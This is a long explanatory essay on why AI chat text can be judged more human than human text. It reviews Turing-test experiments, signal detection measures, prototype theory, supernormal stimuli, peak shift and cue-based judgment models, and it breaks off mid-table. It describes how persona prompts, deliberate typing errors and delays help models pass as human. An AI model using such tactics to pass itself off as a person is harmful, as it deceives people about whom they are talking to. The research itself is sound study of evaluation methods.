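# Why machine text can seem more human than human text, and what that means for evaluations

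## What it means for a machine to be judged more human than a person

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. When the machine was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model instructed to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human in 73% of games.

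The experiment is a version of the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a workable substitute for the question of whether machines can think. In his "imitation game", an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden partners, one human and one machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person. Researchers call the hidden partners witnesses and the interrogator the judge. For decades no machine came close to passing. The Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest that began in 1990, closed without ever awarding its grand prize. Large language models changed that from about 2023, and in a handful of experiments judges have called the machine human more often than they called real people human.

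### Detected, indistinguishable or preferred

In 254 games against GPT-4.5 playing its character, judges chose the machine 185 times (73%) and the real person 69 times. If a machine wrote exactly as people do, judges would have no way to tell the two apart and would choose the machine about half the time over many games. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond pass or fail* that no observer can beat chance when machine and human responses come from matching distributions. For the same reason, no observer can do reliably worse than chance. A machine that wins 73% of the time must therefore write differently from people, and judges must be mistaking the difference for a sign that the writer is human. A commercial AI detector could usually tell the two apart in transcripts from the same experiment. When Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) ran it over pairs of conversations for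 *Inverse Turing Bench*, it picked the human one in 89% of pairs.

News reports that a machine "passed" tend to conflate three outcomes. Judges detect a machine when they reliably pick the real person more than half the time. They did so against ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that won 23% of its games in the 2026 experiment. A machine is indistinguishable when judges do no better and no worse than guessing. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports such a case from Finland, where the final verdicts in 36 games were right 17 times, wrong 16 and undecided 3. Judges prefer a machine when they reliably pick it over the real person more than half the time.

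In the strict sense, the effect is a preference for machine text, meaning that judges call it human more often than they call human text human under the same conditions. Only this preference needs a special explanation, since we would expect indistinguishability from good imitation. Indistinguishability is also harder to prove, because the evidence for it is that nobody found a difference, and small experiments miss differences. The 33 decided verdicts in Finland, for example, are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA in their experiments partly because judges' failure to catch a better machine would mean little if they could not catch even ELIZA.

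A machine can score above 50% in a well-run Turing test if the judges have a mistaken idea of how people write. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) treats 50% as a machine's best possible score and concludes that a higher one shows the experiment was run incorrectly. That conclusion is too strong, because the 50% limit applies only to imitation. But a badly run experiment can also produce a score above 50%, so evaluators have to rule that out in each case.

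Researchers use "pass" for several different thresholds, which adds to the confusion. Turing predicted that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Some later writers turned this into a pass mark of 30%, and others use 50%. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) discusses a stricter rule, under which judges must call the machine human as often as they call people human. A machine could meet all of these thresholds without being judged human more often than people are.

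### How the tests put the question

In the simplest format, a judge reads one piece of writing, such as a dating profile or a poem, and decides whether a person or a machine wrote it. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) describes research in which people distinguished human-written from AI-written online profiles with 50–52% accuracy, though they agreed with one another about which ones sounded human. The judge cannot ask follow-up questions and can compare the text only with their own idea of human writing.

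In a two-party test, the judge has a live conversation with one witness and then answers "human" or "machine". *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest such test, an online game that ran for a month and had over 1.5 million users. Players chatted for two minutes and guessed correctly in 68% of all games and in 60% of games against a bot. Researchers like the format because a game against a machine needs only one human online, which makes the test easy to run.

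In the three-party test, which Turing proposed, the judge faces a machine and a person together and must choose which one is human. The usual score is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% therefore means that judges picked the actual person in 27% of its games. Jones and Bergen expect this version to be harder for machines because the judge knows that exactly one of the two is human and can compare the machine with an actual person instead of relying on a remembered idea of one.

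*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) introduced a "displaced" test, a format closer to scrolling through social media, in which new judges read transcripts of other people's two-party conversations. The 109 student judges called the best GPT-4 witness human more often (78% of the time) than they did real people (58%). The judges who held the original conversations had called that witness human 51% of the time in the sampled transcripts. The students probably did worse because they couldn't ask questions, though Rathi and colleagues caution that the two groups of judges came from different populations.

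Rahimov and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, play a humanlike character in two formats. People identified it correctly in 18 of 41 one-partner chats (44%) and in 22 of 31 side-by-side games (71%). The comparison is suggestive but messy, because the side-by-side games also lasted five minutes instead of two and paid a bonus for correct answers. The one-partner version included no human partners, which makes its 44% very hard to interpret.

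### Why accuracy can mislead in a two-party test

A judge who answers "human" 70% of the time without reading a word will call 70% of machines human, and also 70% of real people. This habit is known as response bias. If an experiment reports only how judges treated the machines, readers cannot distinguish response bias from a strong preference for machines, because they see only that the judge was right about 30% of them.

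In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed undisclosed AI agents in group chats as ordinary teammates. Participants judged 685 AI teammates, calling 358 of them human and 217 AI, and were unsure about the rest. When the unsure answers are excluded, they were right about the AI teammates just 38% of the time. But they judged their human teammates in nearly the same way, calling 495 of 887 human and 245 AI. The agents were indistinguishable from people, but participants did not judge them more human than people.

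A tendency to answer "human" can also hide judges' ability to tell machines from people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) found that judges called GPT-4 human after 54% of five-minute conversations. The title's claim rests on the fact that this is not statistically different from 50%. But judges called real people human 67% of the time, which is significantly more often, so they could tell the difference slightly. GPT-4 scored close to 50% because judges also said "human" more often than not. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test of systems that converse in speech, similarly takes any score above 50% as a sign that listeners cannot tell the system from a person. That inference is safe only if listeners call real people human about half the time.

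Judges can also be biased towards answering "AI", as players generally were in Jones and Bergen's 2023 test, perhaps because they assumed that few humans were online or hated the thought of being fooled. If that bias were strong enough, a machine could be judged human only 45% of the time and still be judged human more often than real people.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the habit from the ability. Its measure of ability is called sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). For a test with one witness at a time:

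d′ = z(share of machines called "machine") − z(share of people called "machine")

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge who leans towards "human" lowers both shares, but under the theory's assumptions d′ does not change. A second number, the criterion, measures the lean. d′ is zero when judges cannot tell machines from people and positive when they can. It is negative when judges separate the two kinds of text but label them the wrong way round, which is the effect discussed here. *Represented but misread* (2026), which uses language models as judges, interprets negative values this way. For a choice between two witnesses, the formula becomes d′ = √2 × z(share of correct choices), which puts the different formats on a common scale.

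| Test and machine | Machine called human | People called human | d′ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues, two-party, various bots | 40% | 73% | 0.87 | detected |
| Jones and Bergen (2024), two-party, GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 0.34 | weakly detected |
| Yan and colleagues, group chat, AI teammates | 52% | 56% | 0.12 | indistinguishable |
| Rathi and colleagues, displaced, best GPT-4 witness | 78% | 58% | −0.57 | preferred |
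| Jones and Bergen (2026), three-party, GPT-4.5 with a character | 73% | 27% | −0.86 | preferred |

Yan and colleagues published their value of d′, and the others were calculated from the published rates. The 73% for people in the first row comes from Jones and Bergen's 2023 account of that game. The models, prompts and judges differ from row to row, so the sign of d′ is more reliable than its exact size. The first column alone suggests that GPT-4 in 2024 and the AI teammates both fooled people more often than not, but neither produced the effect.

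A three-party test removes the lean towards "human" because the judge must call exactly one witness human, but it does not remove other habits. When Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge paired responses, it tended to choose whichever came first. They varied the order, which keeps such a habit from favouring either source.

### What a language model does, and what a persona prompt changes

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To write, it draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that the probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts well how books, news articles, computer code and forum conversations continue. To predict a forum argument well,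 the model has to capture the people in it, including what they want and how they write. A pre-trained model can therefore continue a text in many voices.

Post-training turns this predictor into a chatbot. Developers train the model further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", partly based on which answers people prefer, to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues think of this as selecting and refining one of the many characters that pre-training made available. They are unsure how complete that picture is, but it helps explain what happens in a Turing test, where the Assistant is usually the wrong character to play when trying to pass as human.

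A persona prompt is a set of instructions that researchers place ahead of the conversation, out of the judge's sight. It changes which continuations are probable without changing the model. Jones and Bergen's 2026 prompt described an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with that prompt, compared with 36% when a plainer prompt told it to convince the interrogator it was human and gave it some background about the game and the news. Bergen's interpretation, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, is that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out what appearing humanlike would take.

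In the 2023 experiment, scores depended heavily on such instructions. Judges called GPT-4 human in 50% of games under the best prompt, which described someone young and sassy who types in lower case and is bad at maths, and in 6% under the worst, though the worst was used in only 18 games. Where prompts differed only in how many spelling and grammar errors they asked for, more errors generally meant a higher score. The researchers also delayed the machine's messages to match human typing speed. A win rate such as GPT-4.5's 73% therefore describes a model together with its prompt and the software around it. For the 2026 games, Jones and Bergen chose their models and persona after trying out seven models and five prompts, while the human witnesses were whichever participants were given that role.

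### Candidate explanations

There are four rival explanations for why judges would notice a difference between machine and human text but get the labels backwards. Machine text may be closer than most people's writing to the prototype of human text, meaning the summary of usual features against which people compare a new example. Or it may exaggerate the signals people associate with humans, such as slang and typing errors, and so draw a stronger response than real human text does. Students of animal behaviour call such an exaggerated signal a supernormal stimulus. Judges may instead have the wrong idea of machines, expecting their text to be stiff or faultless and taking anything else for human. Or judges may take text they like to be human, and machines may be good at producing text that people like.

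The human baseline may also have been weak. In the 2023 test, nobody paid or rewarded the witnesses, and some pretended to be an AI for fun. Jones and Bergen warn that this may have lowered the human score and raised the machines'. Rahimov and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by paying both the judge and the human witness a bonus whenever the judge identified the two partners correctly.

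## What prototype theory and supernormal stimuli predict

Prototype theory comes from psychologists' research in the 1960s and 1970s on how people sort things into categories. The idea of a supernormal stimulus comes from biologists' experiments on instinct in animals. When applied to text, the two explanations are harder to tell apart than they first seem. Machine text that seems more human than human text because it is close to the prototype is unusually ordinary, while text that seems so because it is a supernormal stimulus exaggerates some feature. A little arithmetic shows where the two overlap.

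### Better and worse examples of a category

According to a long tradition in philosophy and psychology, a category has a definition, and everything that meets it belongs to the category equally. Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that everyday categories work this way. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she had 209 students rate 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, such as fruit, birds and furniture, from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one. In the instructions, she illustrated the idea with colours, since "some reds are redder than others". The students agreed so closely that when Rosch split them at random into halves, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.97 or higher.

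People rated robins and canaries as more typical birds than penguins and emus, as Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) recount in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*. People are also quicker to confirm that a typical member belongs to its category. Rosch found this link between typicality ratings and speed in 1973, using six items from each of eight categories.

Her instructions distinguished typicality from liking. A person may prefer to own a Pekinese and still think a retriever is a more typical dog. Similarly, a judge could find a text typical of people without enjoying it, so prototype theory differs from the idea that judges take whatever they like to be human.

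But why is a robin a better bird than a penguin? Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, borrowed an answer from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the things a word covers need not have any single feature in common. They can overlap as relatives do, with some sharing a nose and others a chin. Rosch and Mervis proposed that the most typical members are those that overlap most with the rest. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of 120 everyday things, 20 from each of six categories, and scored each thing like this:

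family resemblance = the sum, over all of an item's attributes, of the number of items in the category that have that attribute

The scores correlated with the typicality ratings at 0.84 to 0.94 in all six categories. Almost no attribute applied to all 20 members of a category, but the five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two.

Rosch and Mervis also hypothesised that typical members of a category share few attributes with neighbouring categories, which matters a good deal for machine text. Pictures of chairs seemed less typical the more attributes they shared with sofas, stools and cushions (a correlation of −0.67), and cars seemed less typical the more they shared with trucks, buses and motorcycles (−0.86).

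To test whether neighbouring categories affect how typical a member seems, they invented categories of letter strings. In one category, every string overlapped equally with its fellow members, and students who learned it alongside an unrelated category ranked no string as much more typical than another. Other students learned a category built the same way, but alongside a neighbour that used some of its letters. The strings that shared the fewest letters with the neighbour now scored 5.3 for typicality on average, and those that shared the most scored 1.8. If "human writing" is a category of this kind, which texts seem most human will depend partly on what judges think machine writing looks like.

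### An average that nobody saw

People can also form a prototype without ever seeing it. In 1968 the psychologists Michael Posner and Steven Keele drew patterns of nine dots, treated each as the prototype of a category, and moved the dots to make distorted versions. *Replicating Posner & Keele (1968) with Standard Convolutional Neural Networks* (Van Maldegem, van de Ven et al., 2025) describes one of their experiments and repeats it on image-recognition software. In the original, people learned to sort distorted patterns from three categories, four patterns to each, without seeing the prototypes. In a later test, they sorted the prototypes about as accurately as the patterns they had studied, and more accurately than new distortions.

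Adults typically do this, according to Diamond and Carey's *On the acquisition of pattern encoding skills* (1990). They also forget the quirks of individual patterns faster than their shared features. Posner and Keele found that people who learned more varied patterns were better at sorting new, highly distorted ones, according to their abstract, which Psychology Software Tools reprints.

The task was to sort patterns, not to say which ones were familiar, though popular summaries sometimes say that people "recognised" the unseen average. Some memory experiments did find that people wrongly remembered prototypes they had never been shown, and Rosch and Mervis discuss two theories designed to explain those errors. For text, the sorting result alone means that a message no person wrote could fit a judge's summary of human writing as well as, or better than, most messages people did write.

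### Why nine traits out of ten wins

How large could the advantage be? Suppose judges associate ten traits with human messages, such as lower-case typing, a joke or a complaint about being tired. Each trait occurs in 70% of human messages, and the traits are independent, so that knowing one is present tells you nothing about the others. The chance that a person's message shows exactly k of the ten is then

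P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k traits out of ten. The average is seven. About 12% of messages show nine and 3% show all ten, so only 15% show nine or more.

If the judge picks whichever message has more of the traits, a machine that shows nine every time beats the 85% of people who show eight or fewer. If a coin toss settles ties, it also beats half of the 12% who show nine, so it wins 91% of comparisons overall. Each of the machine's traits is ordinary, but people rarely show so many at once.

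A machine that always showed seven traits would win only 48% of the time, so consistency alone gives no advantage. One that always showed eight would win 73% of the time, which happens to equal GPT-4.5's win rate in Jones and Bergen's three-party test. The numbers in this example are invented, but they show that a machine could do that well without being far from ordinary.

The calculation depends heavily on the traits being independent. In real writing they occur together, so someone who types in lower case probably also uses slang. In the extreme case, 70% of people would show all ten traits and the other 30% would show none. The machine with nine would then lose to the 70% and win only 30% of its games. Real writing must lie somewhere between this case and full independence, so the 91% is best read as the result when the traits are nearly independent.

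The machine with nine of the ten traits could be called either exaggerated or typical, depending on how the prototype is defined. Psychologists have defined it both as the mean of a category's members and as the combination of their most frequent features, and these can be different texts when each trait is either present or absent. The machine seems exaggerated compared with the mean, because it shows two more traits than the average person. But most people show each trait, so the combination of the most frequent features has all ten, and the machine is very close to that.

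Traits that come in amounts, such as a message's length or its number of typing errors, are less ambiguous, because overshooting the average means moving away from the prototype. Even with these traits, being average in everything at once is unusual. If ten such traits vary independently, a typical message is about three standard deviations from the point where all ten are average. A machine that matched every average would be closer to that point than practically any person.

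### Objections to prototype theory

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people store prototypes at all. The main alternative, exemplar theory, is that people remember many individual examples and compare new items with those. Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026) note in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* that exemplar models usually fit better once people know a category well. People know few categories better than human writing.

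Prototype theory and exemplar theory both predict an advantage for text in the middle of human writing, though exemplar theory suggests a smaller one for being exactly in the middle. *Categorization*, a paper on animal cognition, explains the difference with a monkey learning to recognise eagles. If the monkey stores an average, as in prototype theory, a new eagle can match it almost perfectly. If it stores separate eagles, as in exemplar theory, no new eagle can be close to all of them at once, so the sense of a match levels off towards the middle. The central eagle gets the strongest response in both cases.

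The more serious problem is that prototype theory can be fitted to any result after the fact. Whether a slangy machine wins or a polite one, one can say that the human prototype shares its style. To test the theory, researchers have to measure typicality separately, as Rosch did, by asking one group of people how typical the texts are and another group which of them a human wrote. They also have to ask about the right category, because the typical anonymous participant in a five-minute chat experiment may write quite differently from the typical human being.

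### The gull and the red rod

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues studied this behaviour by showing chicks a series of slightly altered model heads. The most effective model was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which looked nothing like a gull. Ross-Smith (2009) recounts this result in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, a doctoral thesis that tested the rod on a related species. Tinbergen and his co-worker Perdeck called the rod a supernormal stimulus in 1950.

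Ross-Smith lists many other examples. Some birds prefer eggs of particular sizes and colours to their own. Female widowbirds favour males with artificially lengthened tails, and male silver-washed fritillary butterflies respond more strongly to wing flashes faster than any female could produce in the wild. Female least auklets prefer males with crests, although males of their species have none. Such preferences favour the larger, louder or more colourful, but they may have a limit.

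In a gull experiment separate from the one with the rod, Tinbergen's team varied the colour of the patch. The chicks pecked more at a black patch than a red one in the original data from 1948, according to *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009), although people often cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen later put the preference for black down to a mistake in the procedure, because the team had shown the red model more often than the others. He adjusted the figures but never ran the corrected experiment.

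Ten Cate and colleagues ran both versions with copies of the old models. When they showed the red model more often than the others, it did not come first, because the chicks lost interest in it more than in the other models. When they showed every model equally often, the red one came first. Tinbergen had therefore guessed correctly, although his data did not establish the point. In a later essay on the episode, ten Cate also considered whether Tinbergen's expectations had influenced the changing account. Machteld (2013) posted part of the essay's abstract on a blog.

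None of this affects the finding about the red rod, but nobody has settled why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest sees the bill from below, so the red patch looks long and thin. Ross-Smith tested that idea and found little support for it. The chicks did tend to choose food that was red, thin or striped, which suggests that their response to the rod may come from their food preferences. Ross-Smith could not rule out a third possibility, that the preference for the rod is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works. Natural selection shapes an animal's responses only to things its ancestors encountered, so it could not have shaped the gull's response to a striped rod.

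The standard complaint about the term "supernormal stimulus" is that it can rename a finding without explaining it. Calling machine text a supernormal stimulus for humanness adds little to the finding that judges prefer it. To make the claim informative, researchers have to name a feature, measure how much of it people normally show, and show that judges respond more strongly when that feature alone exceeds the normal range. The gull researchers could do this because they built their models part by part.

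The nearest equivalent for text so far comes from Jones and Bergen's 2023 test, where spelling and grammar errors gave GPT-4 an advantage. This would support the supernormal account only if the winning versions made more errors than people do.

Another difficulty with text is that chicks peck at red without having learned to, but judges must have learned whatever they respond to in a chat message, such as lower-case typing. A version of the theory that works through learning is therefore more promising.

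### Peak shift

Experimental psychologists found an effect of exactly that kind, called peak shift. In 1959 Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres but not for pecking at a slightly yellower one. When he then showed them other colours, they pecked most at about 540 nanometres, a colour he had never rewarded but which was further from the unrewarded one. Animal researchers have since reported peak shift in other species, though it can be faint. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023) describes an experiment in which bumblebees responded about equally to the rewarded stimulus and to the one just beyond it.

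Kenneth Spence proposed an explanation in 1937, before anyone had a good demonstration. An animal that learns to respond to one stimulus also responds to similar ones, but less so the more they differ. On a graph, these responses form a hill centred on the rewarded stimulus. Learning not to respond to another stimulus forms a hill of avoidance around that one. *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* describes the hills as a positive and a negative bell curve. Subtracting avoidance from response moves the peak away from the avoided stimulus, because avoidance lowers the side of the response hill nearest that stimulus more than the far side.

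Suppose we could score any text for how human-sounding its style is, say by how casual it is. People average 5 and the machines a judge has met average 3. Give both curves a spread of 2, and make the machine curve half as high. The judge's response to a text with score x is then

R(x) = e^(−(x − 5)²/8) − ½ × e^(−(x − 3)²/8)

The 8 is twice the square of the spread. The response is 0.70 for a text at the human average of 5 and peaks at 0.74 for a text near 5.6, so a somewhat exaggerated text gets a slightly stronger response than an average one. Past about 6.2 the response drops below that of an average human text, and at 7 it is only 0.54.

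The size of the shift also depends on how close the two kinds are. If the machines are at 1 instead of 3, the peak moves back to about 5.2. This agrees with the remark in *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?* that peak shift is most prominent when the stimuli are very similar.

*When time matters* (2026) notes that if the stimuli to avoid lie at equal distances on both sides of the rewarded one, their effects should cancel and the peak should stay where it was. Judges who have met both stiff chatbots and chatbots that try too hard to be casual might therefore show no shift.

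In people, an apparent peak shift can also come from following a rule. Someone who has learned to tell two shades of green apart may conclude that "the bluer one is right" and apply this to every new pair. Their response then keeps rising instead of peaking and falling. According to *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, true peak shift emerges when conditions hinder the use of rules. *When time matters* mentions that the peak in human data could also appear when some people follow a rule about the relation between the stimuli and others go by similarity. A judge in a Turing test has minutes to think and can easily reason that the sloppier typist must be the person, so rules seem at least as likely an explanation as Spence's two gradients.

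The weakest point in applying peak shift to text is the training. Hanson's pigeons learned through reward, whereas a judge rarely finds out which of the messages they have read came from a machine. Years of using openly labelled chatbots may provide similar training, but that is a guess, and those chatbots were mostly playing the Assistant rather than a bored young person who uses slang.

### A sensible judge with an outdated picture

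Exaggeration can pay without any quirk of perception. Keep the same scale, and imagine a judge who reasons flawlessly from what they believe: people average 5, machines average 3, both have a standard deviation of 2, and a text is equally likely to come from either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person wrote a text with score x are the ratio of the two bell curves at that point. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

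log-odds that a person wrote it = ((x − 3)² − (x − 5)²)/8 = x/2 − 2

At 5 the log-odds are 0.5, which makes the probability of a human author 62%. At 7 the log-odds are 1.5 and the probability is 82%. The judge knows that a text at 7 is less typical of people than one at 5. It is still better evidence of a human author, because the likelihood of such a text falls by a larger factor for the machines the judge has in mind than it does for people.

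This judge would do as well as anyone could if machines really averaged 3, but not once someone builds a machine that writes at 7. The table compares the peak-shift response with the views of two sensible judges, one who still thinks machines average 3 and one who has learned that they now average 7.

| Style score of the text | Peak-shift response | Probability of "human" if the judge thinks machines average 3 | Probability of "human" if the judge thinks machines average 7 |
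|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 | 38% | 82% |
| 5 (the average person) | 0.70 | 62% | 62% |
| 5.6 | 0.74 | 69% | 55% |
| 7 | 0.54 | 82% | 38% |
| 9 | 0.13 | 92% | 18% |

The effect is stronger in a three-party test. The judge with the outdated picture picks whichever witness has the higher score, so a machine that scores 7 beats the 84% of people who score below 7. Once the judge's picture is up to date, the machine wins 16% of the time with the same messages. This account combines two explanations for the effect that might seem to conflict. The machine exaggerates, and the exaggeration works because the judge has the wrong idea of machines.

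The outdated judge's confidence keeps rising in the table because the judge assumes that both kinds of writer have the same spread. If the judge instead thinks machines vary more than people, with a standard deviation of 3 rather than 2, its confidence peaks at a score of 6.6 and falls back to 50% by 10, as very odd texts start to look like malfunctions.

This account also risks being untestable, because one could explain almost any pattern of verdicts by inventing beliefs that would make it reasonable. To test it, researchers must find out what judges expect of machines before showing them any texts, for example by asking them to describe or write a typical machine message.

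### Ideals and caricatures

In prototype theory, the most typical member of a category is sometimes the one closest to an ideal rather than the average. In 1985 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou examined categories that people put together for a purpose, such as foods to eat on a diet. The best diet food has close to no calories, rather than the average number for diet foods. Barsalou found that typicality in these categories depended on closeness to an ideal, and that ideals also contributed to typicality in some ordinary categories. *RUBubbles as a novel tool to study categorization learning* accordingly allows for prototypes based on either means or ideal values. It also lists "super stimulus" among the terms researchers have used for a prototype, so the vocabularies of prototype theory and supernormal stimuli overlap.

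"Human" might be such a category for a judge in a Turing test. The judge is looking for signs of a person and may have in mind someone warm, funny and spontaneous. Most strangers don't come across that way in five minutes of typing, so a machine playing that character would be closer to the ideal than the average human participant. Here too, the ideal needs independent evidence. Barsalou collected separate ratings of how close each item was to the ideal and how similar it was to other members, then checked which ratings predicted typicality. Researchers could do the same with chat transcripts.

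Caricatures are another case in which people respond best to exaggeration. A caricaturist exaggerates the differences between a face and the average face. In 1987, Rhodes, Brennan and Carey found that viewers recognised computer-drawn caricatures of familiar people faster than accurate line drawings. When asked for the best likeness, viewers chose only a slight exaggeration.

Findings about caricatured faces may not apply directly to machine text. Enlarging the differences between a friend's face and other faces makes the friend easier to recognise. Deciding whether a face is real is a different task, and AI-generated faces that pass for real tend to be close to average. A caricature of humanness would have to enlarge whatever separates people from machines, and what seems to separate them depends on what judges believe about machines.

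### Predictions that separate the theories

Three kinds of evidence could tell these accounts apart: where the winning text lies relative to the human average, what happens when the machine exaggerates further, and whether judges change their verdicts when they get a new idea of what machines are like. The entries below follow from the theories above.

| Account | Winning text | Further exaggeration | Correcting the judge's idea of machines |
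|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype as a plain average | at the human average | hurts at once | changes nothing |
| Prototype with a contrasting category, as in Rosch and Mervis | near the average, on the side away from supposed machine style | soon hurts | moves the winning text |
| Ideal | at the ideal, beyond most people | helps until the text reaches the ideal | changes little |
| Supernormal stimulus, unlearned | beyond the normal human range | helps, up to some limit | changes little at first |
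| Peak shift | slightly beyond the average | soon hurts | moves the winning text, after new training |
| Outdated picture of machines | can be far beyond the average | keeps helping, unless judges think machines vary more than people | can turn a win into a loss |

To work out where the winning text sits relative to human text, researchers need to measure how strongly it shows each feature. A checklist of traits that are either present or absent isn't enough, because a machine text with nine of ten traits counts as both closer to the prototype and further from the average. Knowing that machine text is more predictable overall than human text isn't enough either, since a text can be average in its word choice and extreme in its friendliness.

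To test exaggeration, researchers can write several versions of the same message, increasing one feature step by step until it is well past anything people do. Judges' ratings should start to fall at the average if the plain prototype account is right, and a little past it under peak shift. A steady climb would suggest a rule or an outdated picture. Ratings will eventually fall in most series because any judge will suspect a parody at some point, so where they start to fall is more informative than whether they do. Researchers should also consider how much the feature varies among real people. Even natural differences matter in gulls. Velando, Kim and Noguera (2013) report in *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* that variation in the size of the spot within its normal range strongly affected how hard chicks begged.

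The third kind of evidence is the easiest to collect and probably the most informative. Researchers could choose a set of texts in which judges find the machine's writing more human than people's, show half of a group of judges examples of how current machines write when playing a character, and then have the whole group judge the set. If the machine text keeps its advantage among the judges who saw the examples, they are responding to the text itself, either because it is typical or because it is close to an ideal. If the advantage shrinks or reverses, judges' beliefs about machines were producing it.

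A reversal would not show which belief-based account is right, since Rosch and Mervis's version of prototype theory, peak shift and the outdated picture all allow for one. If the response survived a few examples, that would not prove that learning can't change it. Ross-Smith's gull chicks hatched ready to peck at a wide range of objects, and experience quickly changed which ones they pecked.

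## Experiments in which people judge single texts

When judges see only a single profile, poem or story, researchers can measure its features and compare them with the verdicts to learn which cues mislead judges. In the most thorough of these experiments, which Stanford HAI described, people judged online profiles and did little better than guessing.

### Online profiles

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) ran six experiments in which 4,600 people judged 7,600 self-descriptions. For the three main experiments, they collected real profiles of Airbnb hosts, OkCupid daters and freelancers on a site called Guru, then trained language models on them to write more. GPT-2 wrote the imitation Airbnb profiles and GPT-3 wrote the others. Both are OpenAI models from before ChatGPT, so the results are outdated as evidence of what machines can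 write, but they are still informative about how people judge texts.

Each participant read 12 or 16 profiles, half of them machine-written, and rated each on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". An answer of "not sure" counted as suspicion of a machine. Accuracy was between 50% and 52% in all three experiments. Half of the people judging dating profiles could earn a bonus worth more than twice their basic pay by getting at least nine out of twelve right, and they were right 51.6% of the time. Half of those judging freelancer profiles learned after every answer whether it was correct, and they were right 51.2% of the time.

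The failure of feedback is only weak evidence against the idea that judges go wrong because they have a mistaken picture of machines. A dozen corrections is very few when every profile offers many possible cues and most of them are weak. The pigeons in experiments on peak shift received far more training.

Participants' answers agreed slightly more than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so they must have shared some ideas about how machines write. The profiles also contained usable evidence of who wrote them. Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,300 other people whether the profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without asking who wrote them. These readers found repetition in 12.7% of the machine profiles and 7.1% of the human ones, and nonsense in 13.6% and 9.6%. In one GPT-2 profile, for example, the host praised the snow "that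 we get to ski during the summer".

A simple rule classified a profile as machine-written if at least one in three of these readers had flagged nonsense or repetition. Its accuracy was a modest 58.8%, but that was higher than the accuracy of the people who were trying to identify the author.

### Cues that judges use and cues that work

The psychologist Egon Brunswik devised the "lens model" in the mid-twentieth century to describe how people judge something they cannot observe directly, such as whether a stranger is lying. They rely on cues, as if looking through a lens. Each cue has a validity, which is how well it predicts the truth, and a weight, which is how heavily people rely on it. Researchers apply this approach to judgments of machine text by fitting two statistical models to the same features of the texts. One predicts who wrote each text, and the other predicts what the judges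 said.

A standard equation connects the two. If we leave out anything judges notice that the measured cues miss, it reads

r = G × R(truth) × R(judges)

where r is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. R(truth) is how well the cues predict the real author, and R(judges) is how well they predict the verdicts. G is the correlation between the predictions of the two models, so it measures whether judges weight the cues in the right direction and proportion.

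The effect requires r to be negative, and since neither R can be negative, G must be. People may guess at chance because the cues are worthless or because they use informative cues badly, and the equation separates these two cases.

Jakesch and colleagues fitted both models with 15 cues, eight of which are in the table. An odds ratio above 1 in the middle column means that judges were more likely to think a profile was machine-written if it had more of that cue. In the last column, it means that a profile with more of that cue was more likely to actually be machine-written.

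| Cue | Judged machine-written (odds ratio) | Actually machine-written (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 (no reliable link) |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 (no reliable link) |

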